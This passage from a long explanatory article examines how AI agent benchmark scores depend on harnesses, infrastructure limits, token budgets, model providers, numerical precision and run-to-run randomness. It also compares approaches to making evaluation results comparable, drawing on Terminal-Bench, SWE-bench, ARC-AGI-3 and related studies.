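| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Going from the minimal to the full harness raises the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changes it by at most 5 points.

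Analysis of variance, which BenchCouncil's researchers applied to CPUs, can divide up the variation in this table. For the harnesses, take the distance of each column average from the overall average, square it, add up the results and multiply by the three models in each column:

3 × [(53.2 − 58.1)² + (58.0 − 58.1)² + (63.2 − 58.1)²] ≈ 150

The same calculation with the row averages gives about 5 for the models. The squared distances of all nine scores from 58.1 add up to about 171, and subtracting the harness and model amounts leaves 16 for interaction and noise. The harness therefore accounts for 88% of the variation and the model for 3%.

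Zhang, Xu and colleagues report a less extreme ratio of 7.8. They calculate the variance between models separately within each harness, and the variance between harnesses separately for each model, then average each. Both averages then include the interaction and noise:

(150.1 + 16.3) ÷ (5.1 + 16.3) ≈ 7.8

About three-quarters of the variance attributed to the model is therefore interaction and noise. With those removed, the harness sum is about 30 times the model sum.

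### How much the grid proves

Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked the three models because they had nearly identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance between models was likely to be small from the start. The thesis covers only models of similar ability, which makes it partly true by definition. The researchers also acknowledge that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to pick the models.

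The restriction is still reasonable for some purposes. People often use leaderboards to choose between the top few models, which tend to have similar scores. It helps them to know that a better harness could raise a model's score by more than the difference between those models.

The harnesses, by contrast, were deliberately chosen to be very different. The minimal one has no retries, no checking and no way to shorten its context, and few developers would choose it for serious work. Leaving it out reduces the harness sum from 150 to 40, the models' sum to 2 and the remainder to 14, so the harness still accounts for most of the total. But the full harness is the improved harness plus features meant to raise the score, and a researcher could make the variance almost as large or small as they liked by choosing different harnesses.

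Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each pair of models under each pair of harnesses and found that switching harnesses reversed the models' ranking in six of the nine combinations. They treat this as evidence that the model and the harness interact.

Three models and three harnesses can produce at most six reversals. For any two models, such as GPT-5.4 and Kimi, the same model must lead under at least two of the three harnesses, so at most two of the three comparisons between harnesses can show a reversal. There are three pairs of models, which gives a maximum of six.

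Luck could easily produce six reversals. Suppose the models were equally good and chance alone set their order in each harness. A given pair of models would have the same leader in all three harnesses a quarter of the time, giving no reversals, and would have two reversals the rest of the time. The average would be 1.5 reversals per pair, or 4.5 across the three pairs. All six possible reversals would occur in 17 of 36 equally likely cases, or 47% of the time.

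Two of the six reversals also depend on a single attempt. In the improved harness, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. Kimi trails GPT-5.4 in the other two harnesses.

The choice of issues adds more uncertainty here than variation between runs, since the two runs of every pairing differ by at most one point. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 issues, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 points, and the largest gap between models in the grid is 5. The interaction may therefore be real for these 100 issues but not appear on a different 100. The benefit of the full harness over the minimal one is much more certain, because all three models gained at least 8.5 points.

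### The same calculation on larger grids

The published scores of two larger studies allow a fairer test of the thesis. The table breaks down the variation in those scores in the same way. "Closest models" means the eight models in Harness-Bench whose average scores were between 65.8 and 70.7. It excludes Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which scored well below the rest.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and noise |
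|---|---|---|---|
| 3 models, 3 purpose-built harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Same, without the minimal harness | 4% | 71% | 25% |
| Claw-SWE-Bench: 3 models, 7 harnesses | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| Harness-Bench: 10 models, 7 harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Harness-Bench: 8 closest models, 7 harnesses | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Harness-Bench: 8 closest models, without Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |

In both larger grids as a whole, the model affects scores far more than the harness does. This does not contradict the thesis, because some of the models differ a lot in ability. The eight closest models are a better test, and among them the two effects are about equal.

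Most of the harness effect among those eight comes from Nanobot, the weakest harness. Without it, the sum of squares for the harnesses falls from 97 to 10, while the sum for the models stays near 100. The model effect also depends on an outlier, the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing it as well reduces the models' sum to 22, compared with 12 for the harnesses. Among seven similar models in six widely used harnesses, neither the choice of model nor the choice of harness makes much difference to the average score.

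Zhang, Xu and colleagues say their thesis would fail if tests pairing similar models with different harnesses on long tasks showed more variance from models than from harnesses. By that standard, Harness-Bench is evidence against the thesis, though only mild, because it ran each pairing once and its tasks, which averaged about 16 model calls, may be shorter than those the researchers had in mind.

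Stronger models' scores depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much its score varied across harnesses, or −0.67 without Qwen. Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect the harness's effect to grow, noting that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. The correlation comes from ten models tested at one time, so it can't show how the effect will change, but it is evidence against the idea that harnesses must matter more as models get better.

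A ratio of variances also doesn't show whether a different harness would change the ranking, which is what a leaderboard's readers most need to know. A large harness effect makes the ranking unreliable only when it differs between models, which is an interaction between model and harness. Claude and GPT-5 both lost 34 points in the general-purpose harness and kept their places, but MiniMax went from first to last on LOCA-Bench when the harness changed.

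### Why the studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly because they compared different kinds of harnesses. The large gaps on SWE-bench Verified Mini were between a coding harness and a general-purpose one. The small gaps found by METR, Vats and Golev, and Li, Yang and colleagues were between harnesses that developers already use for similar work. In Harness-Bench, the six harnesses other than Nanobot average between 67.3 and 68.7 for the eight closest models. Once a harness gives the model workable tools and returns errors clearly, further differences in design seem to matter less on ordinary tasks.

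Differences between harnesses can matter again when context space is limited. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two versions of one harness. The first sent the model the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the context filled up and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a context limit of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 issues with the first version and 72 with the second. Without any adjustment, the second version also helped three other models.

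With a large context window, the two versions had similar results on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test. On a third benchmark, the second version's patches still fixed a larger share of tests on average. Shortening the context therefore helps most when space is scarce, which may help explain the large gaps on LOCA-Bench and the small ones on VitaBench.

Shortening can also do damage. Yao and colleagues inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash in Nanobot. In 38 of them, the harness replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. During one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of the same source code and did not begin writing its fix until the 46th request.

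Longer tasks give a harness more chances to help or hinder, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect larger effects there. The experiments don't support length alone as an explanation for the size of the effect. Li, Yang and colleagues used the longest tasks, up to 12 hours, and found some of the smallest differences. Their agents received a score for each version they tried, so a model could notice a failed change and return to an earlier version without special help from the harness. The harness might matter more on long tasks without such feedback, but none of these studies varied feedback and length separately.

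How well a harness suits the kind of work seems to matter more than whether the model's developer made it. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness made for one benchmark usually beat their general-purpose one on that benchmark, including in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. *Beyond Final Scores* gives a small example of how narrow such gains can be. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote parts of a harness after studying another model's work on three software optimisation tasks. The new version raised the average score by 0.12 on those tasks and 0.06 on similar ones, with no clear gain on unrelated ones.

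Many researchers worry that a model gains an unfair advantage from a *native harness*, one built by the model's own developer. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models in OpenCode for *Doc2Harness* because they thought Claude Code might favour Claude models and Codex might favour GPT models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code and 45.9% in a standard harness. That gap could mean that Claude Code suits Claude in particular, or that it is a better harness for any model.

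The larger grids show little sign that models generally do better in their own developer's harness. On Harness-Bench's 274 tasks, OpenAI's Codex came sixth of seven harnesses for two OpenAI models and fifth for the third. All three did better in Claude Code. Codex came first for two of them on the multimodal tasks, but there were only 26 of those. On Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek's harness came fourth of seven for DeepSeek's model.

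The apparent size of the harness effect can also depend on the scoring rule. With the model GLM-5.3, OpenCode and Codex differ by only 1.8 points in average score on Harness-Bench, because both finish most parts of most tasks. But OpenCode completes every part of a task 35.8% of the time and Codex 22.3%, a gap of 13.5 points. The choice between them therefore matters more to users who need the whole task done than to those who can use partly finished work.

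## 2025 and 2026: machine resources, time limits and model serving

Whichever harness an agent uses, its score can depend on the computer that runs its commands. The computer hardly matters for a test like MMLU, where the answer is a letter that any machine can check. But on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, an agent may have to install software, compile an old program or train a small neural network. If it runs short of memory or time, it can fail even if its plan was sound.

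*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides each Terminal-Bench task into five parts: an instruction, a container with the necessary files, a reference solution, a set of tests, and limits on processors, memory and time. Differences between the servers running the model can affect written answers as well as agents' actions.

### Six settings for the same agent

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the benchmark's tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

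Anthropic's setup and the leaderboard's both used the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for each task, but they enforced those amounts differently. A container system has one setting for the memory it guarantees a container and another for the memory use at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, which left no room for brief spikes in memory use, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated them.

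Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six settings, ranging from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. The table shows three of these settings.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the noise (p = 0.40) |
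| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

If resources had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the last row would appear less than 1% of the time.

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. This barely raised the score, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that would not have crashed at the lower setting. With more resources, the agent could use methods that the limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

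One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing the standard data-science packages. If the memory limit is tight, the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

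The memory limit therefore changes the gaps between models' scores on this task, though Anthropic does not report whether it changed their ranking. The limit affected Anthropic's other models in the same direction but by different amounts, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

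Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount of resources and the level at which the system kills a container. The two should be far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that the choice between them doesn't change the score. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know the settings matched. The 6-point gap is between two extremes, and two laboratories that follow the benchmark's recommendations would probably differ by less.

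### Repairs to 28 tasks

Some tasks are faulty on any machine. People and language models had checked Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to examine those reports, the task files and records of earlier runs. The agents also proposed repairs and reran the reference solutions. The benchmark's maintainers decided what to change.

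The audit found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired set as version 2.1 in May. In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. Twelve tasks depended on something external that had changed, such as a software package or a website. Eight had an unsuitable environment, often with too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one problem.

The repairs set a minimum for resources. Where a limit had been too tight, the maintainers either restored roughly what the task's author had proposed or allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This ensures that the task is possible, but an agent that finds a different valid solution may need more resources.

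Five tasks account for most of the change in scores. The pass rate on each rose from at most 15% in version 2.0 to more than 50% after the repairs, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Together, these five tasks raise the average score across all 89 tasks by about 3.4 points. Other repairs lowered scores. On one task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because a broken setup had let wrong answers pass.

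Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, about 12 points, and climbed three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

The order of the agents stayed broadly the same, with a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical. With *n* agents and no ties, it is

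ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where *d* is the number of places an agent moves. For 19 agents, 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. The old leaderboard was a good guide to which agents were strong and which were weak, but a poor one to the order of neighbours. Some of the movement may also be luck, because the agents had to run again on the new version.

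### When the slower agent runs out of time

More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original to find out how many of these agents could have finished.

With the usual time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own simple harness. Longer limits closed most of that gap, and for GPT-5.4 mini they shrank the gap from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. The original gap therefore still matters to someone who needs an answer within minutes, but it matters little to someone who leaves an agent running overnight.

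Extra time also made the effect of the repairs easier to see. GLM 5.1 running in Claude Code solved eight more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0. It overtook GPT-5.4 running in Terminus-2, which solved about the same number on both versions.

When a test has a time limit, the score also depends on how busy the model's servers are. If they are busy, the model generates text more slowly and gets less done before the deadline. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day and suspects that server load is the cause, but it has not measured the effect.

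The Terminal-Bench maintainers have since made time limits much less important. In version 3.0, they began telling agents how long they had. In version 4.0, from August 2026, they gave every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely run out of time. They set processor and memory allocations by Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more than needed and then choosing a level that did not affect the scores.

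Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still sometimes hit the time limit or the limit on output length.

With generous limits, however, a score no longer reflects how efficiently an agent works. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%, each in its developer's harness. Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens, so a buyer would need to see the cost as well as the score.

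### Version numbers that tell users what to do

Version 4.0 also removed eight tasks and fixed 19. The team now uses a three-part version number so that people know which old results they can keep.

| Number that changes | Typical change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | New tasks, different instructions, more memory | Run the agents again |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Tests that no longer reject valid answers | Grade the saved work again |
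| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Clearer documentation, a fixed software version | Keep them |

Since version 3.0, the benchmark has saved the files an agent produces and tested them in a separate container. This makes it possible to regrade the files, which costs far less than running the agent again.

Version 2.1 came before this scheme. It changed instructions and memory limits, so the new rules would have required a new first number. Scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1 therefore come from two different tests, even though the names suggest a minor update.

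### Scores at different token budgets

A token limit can cut off an answer, as a time limit can. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and changed only the maximum length of its replies.

| Maximum length (tokens) | Replies cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
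| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The second row is the most dangerous because 51.55% looks like a believable result for a mediocre model, while almost anyone would investigate a score of 0.08%. Reporting the share of replies that were cut off would expose the problem.

Agents can use millions of tokens, and extra tokens may keep improving their scores for a long time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots scores against the number of tokens used. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran six models on five benchmarks in the same simple harness, which replaced older steps with a summary when the context grew too long. Models could submit up to 999 answers in one run.

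The height of the curve at a budget of *t* tokens is

S(t) = (s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + s_N(t)) ÷ N

Here *N* is the number of runs, and sᵢ(t) is 1 if run *i* submits a correct answer within its first *t* tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of an agent's four runs first succeed after 0.5 million, 2 million and 6 million tokens, and the fourth never succeeds. The same agent's correct score is then 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 3 million and 75% at 10 million.

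The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets evaluators typically use. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has questions for experts in many fields, and HealthBench tests medical advice.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
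| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The budget grew by only 37% on Terminal-Bench but tenfold on FrontierMath, so the small gain on Terminal-Bench does not show that tokens matter less there. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the models varied widely.

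Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. Giving every model the same small budget can therefore hide much of a newer model's advantage.

The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. Scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam between the first submission and the last. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not. People who don't know the answer to their question cannot give that feedback.

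The curve cannot fall, because a correct submission counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores without feedback fell on most of the benchmarks. Scores counted this way are closer to what a user would get.

### The same model from different companies

Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and offer it as a service, so an evaluator can often choose among many providers. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. Each score was the average of four runs. Every model's scores varied by provider.

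Some of the causes were faults. Providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or unfinished replies, or cut replies off sooner than advertised. Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss-120B performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release.

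Because Epoch AI scored requests that kept failing as wrong answers, part of the difference reflects reliability, not the quality of the replies.

The choice of interface can affect scores even with a single provider. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the widely used one that OpenAI introduced.

Providers sometimes serve a different model from the one they advertise, although this seems rare. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell", because each model tends to give characteristic answers. Of 96 services on OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they claimed to offer. One was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

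Differences in settings were more common. Among 15 services for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had reasoning switched on for nearly every request, one for 38% of requests, and three for none. Parikh also compared how many input tokens services billed for identical messages. Nineteen of 95 billed for more tokens than their competitors, which suggests that they add hidden text or format the prompt differently. Parikh ran no benchmarks, so the study shows how often such differences occur but not how much they change a score.

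### Rounding and shared batches

Providers can save memory and computing time by storing a model's numbers less precisely. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on a combined quality measure ranged from 73.8 to 78.6. On two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the six services that used 8-bit numbers scored on average 5.5 and 9.0 points lower, respectively, than the 13 that used 16-bit numbers.

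Those services also differed in their hardware and software, so precision may not explain the whole gap. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 9 points amounts to fewer than three problems. The paper also gives the largest gap on that test as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another.

*HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether a model's decisions about a past date draw on knowledge of what happened later. It compares results for one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at different levels of numerical precision. One measure was 19.3 points with 8-bit numbers and 17.2 with 4-bit numbers, close enough to count as stable, but it failed the stability test with 16-bit numbers. Changing the precision can therefore affect the result, so evaluators need to report which precision they used.

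Rounding also explains why identical requests can produce different replies, because it can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a calculator keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. Usually this has no visible effect. But if two possible next words are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then differ too.

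Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as saying that model services give varying replies mainly because the batch size changes with the number of other users, which affects rounding in the calculation. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely word, but rounding can still change which word that is. Parikh cites a test in which the model Qwen3 235B gave 80 different replies to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. Thinking Machines has published code that makes the calculation independent of the batch size.

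Different replies often get the same score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares four programs for running models on GSM8K. Across the four programs, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 84.00% and 84.22%, but DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored between 74.07% and 78.62%.

Reasoning models write more before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to take effect. Their two most likely next words are also often nearly tied, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The paper tested the same DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 9% with 16-bit numbers but hardly varied with 32-bit numbers, which round much less.

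### How much is luck

An agent's run contains many model replies, and each one affects the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. It tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with each of the 12 setups run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 agent runs.

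Within each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The range somewhat overstates the problem because it compares only the luckiest and unluckiest runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5, two runs picked at random differ by about 1.7 points on average, which is still enough to produce many of the small improvements that papers report.

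Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one of the harnesses, while Devstral-2 scored practically the same at both temperatures. Comparing the two models at temperature zero would therefore have put DeepSWE-preview at a disadvantage.

The researchers traced one pair of runs in detail. In both, Qwen3-32B was set to temperature zero and asked to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens the model produced were identical in both runs. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, found the right place and solved the task.

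An agent's score on a single task can vary much more between runs than its benchmark average. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an office task on which the same agent scored from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

This variation is also why the number of attempts matters. In the harness used for its training, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure is more relevant to a user who can recognise a good answer among several, and the 15.5% figure to one who needs the agent to work every time.

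Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs it takes to detect a real difference. Their figures match a standard formula:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, both in points. The constants are set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

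Extra runs do not reduce errors that stay the same each time, such as the effect of a tight memory limit. Server load changes from hour to hour but may be much the same for ten runs that start together, so Anthropic advises evaluators to spread their runs over different times and days.

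## 2025 and 2026: four ways to make scores comparable

Evaluators handle test conditions such as the harness, time limit and memory in four ways, and the best one depends on what the reader wants to find out.

| Approach | Question it answers best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use one condition for every model | Which model should a developer build on? | The condition may suit some models better |
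| Let each system run at its best | Which product should a customer buy, and what could a model do at most? | The score mixes the model with its maker's engineering |
| Vary the conditions on purpose | Does the result hold in other setups? | The cost multiplies with every condition |
| Publish the conditions | Are these two scores comparable? | A mismatch remains after people know about it |

Bordes and colleagues make a similar point in Eval Factsheets, their standard form for describing AI evaluations. People choosing between models need standard conditions, while people deciding whether a model is ready for release need a cautious test that covers rare failures. One test can serve both groups, but their priorities often conflict.

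### One harness for every model

In a *locked-harness* comparison, the evaluator runs every model in the same specified harness. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Epoch AI recommends this for SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent, a small harness that gives the model little more than a command line. Scale AI, a data company, uses standard software for its leaderboard on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

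The strongest argument for a locked harness is that it keeps differences between harnesses from being confused with differences between models. Testing models in the same harness used to be rare. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results for the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list in the same harness.

A current example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. An agent has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, describes its methods in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry from one step to the next. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, achieved a best score of 62.7% in this harness. ARC Prize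 argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

A shared harness can still favour one model. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists results for two leading models, each run in its developer's own harness and in Terminus 2, the benchmark's simple harness.

| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
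| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model runs in its own developer's harness, and Claude Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both run in the same harness. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is safest to treat the models as tied in both comparisons.

A fault in a shared harness affects every score that depends on it. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard all their results from one customer-service harness because of a data leak they found only after paying for the runs. Shared harnesses also need upkeep. When OpenAI removed one option from its interface for the o3 and o4-mini models, several harnesses stopped working with those models.

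Readers should also check that a "standardized" leaderboard used one harness throughout. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, noted in September 2026 that Scale had marked the top three public entries on its board as mini-SWE-agent runs. That suggests the entries below them used other harnesses. If so, readers cannot tell from the board how much of the top three's lead comes from the models.

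### Every system at its best

Model developers often prefer to test a model with the features they built for it. OpenAI argued for this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests, so it didn't have to start over each time. The other turned on *compaction*, which shortens the record of a long conversation to make room for more. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. Developers can use both features through OpenAI's interface, so a test without them may understate the performance developers would get.

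ARC Prize now reports a second set of scores with such features switched on, using its Provider Adapter harness. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

The case for running a system at its best is strongest when evaluators want to know whether a model is dangerous, because a low score could lead a company to release it without enough protection. Safety researchers call drawing out a model's full abilities *capability elicitation*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test with 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns, though a real attacker could let the model continue. Sol exploited the flaws 5.5% of the time under that limit, and 11.5% of the time at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

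METR's comparison of harnesses shows how much careful work elicitation takes. METR modified Claude Code and Codex to tell the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out. It then read the records of tasks on which these harnesses had done much worse than its own. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because it contained an extra space or line break, so METR rescored those runs. An evaluator who does this work for one model but not another gives the first model an advantage.

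This is the main weakness of the approach, because the score depends partly on how much effort went into the setup. Choosing the best of several results also lets luck raise the score. OpenAI reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels. Suppose all six levels were equally good and each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents. The best of six would then beat the average by about 1.9 points (1.27 × 1.5), an advantage that a company testing only one level would not get.

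A leaderboard can create the same bias. On its Terminal-Bench 2.0 page, Epoch AI charts every submitted pairing of model and harness, but its leaderboard lists only the best pairing for each model. A model that many teams submit therefore has more chances to get a lucky result. Epoch AI also warns that some harnesses adjust the reasoning effort themselves, in ways that an evaluator can neither detect nor correct.

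The highest score may also come from a setting that few customers would pay for. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the cost per task on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an AI's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort and $44.70 at maximum effort, where it scored lower than at the next level down. Claude Opus 5.5 has half Fable's token prices, but at maximum effort it cost $12.82 per task for nearly the same score as Fable at high effort. A buyer therefore needs the cost and the effort level next to the score.

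### Varying the conditions on purpose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend a grid of tests in which at least two models each run in the same two or more harnesses. Evaluators keep everything else the same, including the tasks, their order, the machine, the scoring code and the stopping rules. The harnesses must differ in a way that should matter, such as how they shorten the context or report errors.

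A grid can reveal an interaction, which no test with a single harness can do. The researchers suggest counting how often two models swap places and reporting a statistic called partial eta squared:

η² = SS(interaction) ÷ (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

SS is the sum of squares, the measure of variation used in the earlier analysis of their experiment, and SS(error) is the variation between repeat runs of the same pairing. The run-by-run scores from their grid give an interaction sum of about 32.6 and an error sum of 3.0, so the statistic is 32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 3.0), or 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

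That evidence of an interaction is weaker than it looks, because the error term leaves out the larger uncertainty from the choice of issues. Zhang, Xu and colleagues themselves warn that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids.

The main drawback is cost, since the number of attempts is a product:

attempts = models × harnesses × other settings × repeats × tasks

The experiment took 3 × 3 × 2 × 100 = 1,800 attempts and cost $215.79, or about 12 cents each. The table shows how the total cost of testing 100 tasks grows as evaluators add conditions, first at that price and then at $6.72, Fable 5.2's cost on FrontierCode.

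| Grid | Attempts | Cost at 12 cents | Cost at $6.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models, 2 harnesses, 1 run | 400 | $48 | $2,688 |
| 3 models, 3 harnesses, 2 runs | 1,800 | $216 | $12,096 |
| Same, with 3 levels of reasoning effort | 5,400 | $647 | $36,288 |
| Same, with 2 memory limits as well | 10,800 | $1,295 | $72,576 |

The last grid is still small, with one prompt, one time limit and one company serving each model. Almost any laboratory could afford it on cheap tasks, but few university groups could pay $72,576 to compare three models on one benchmark.

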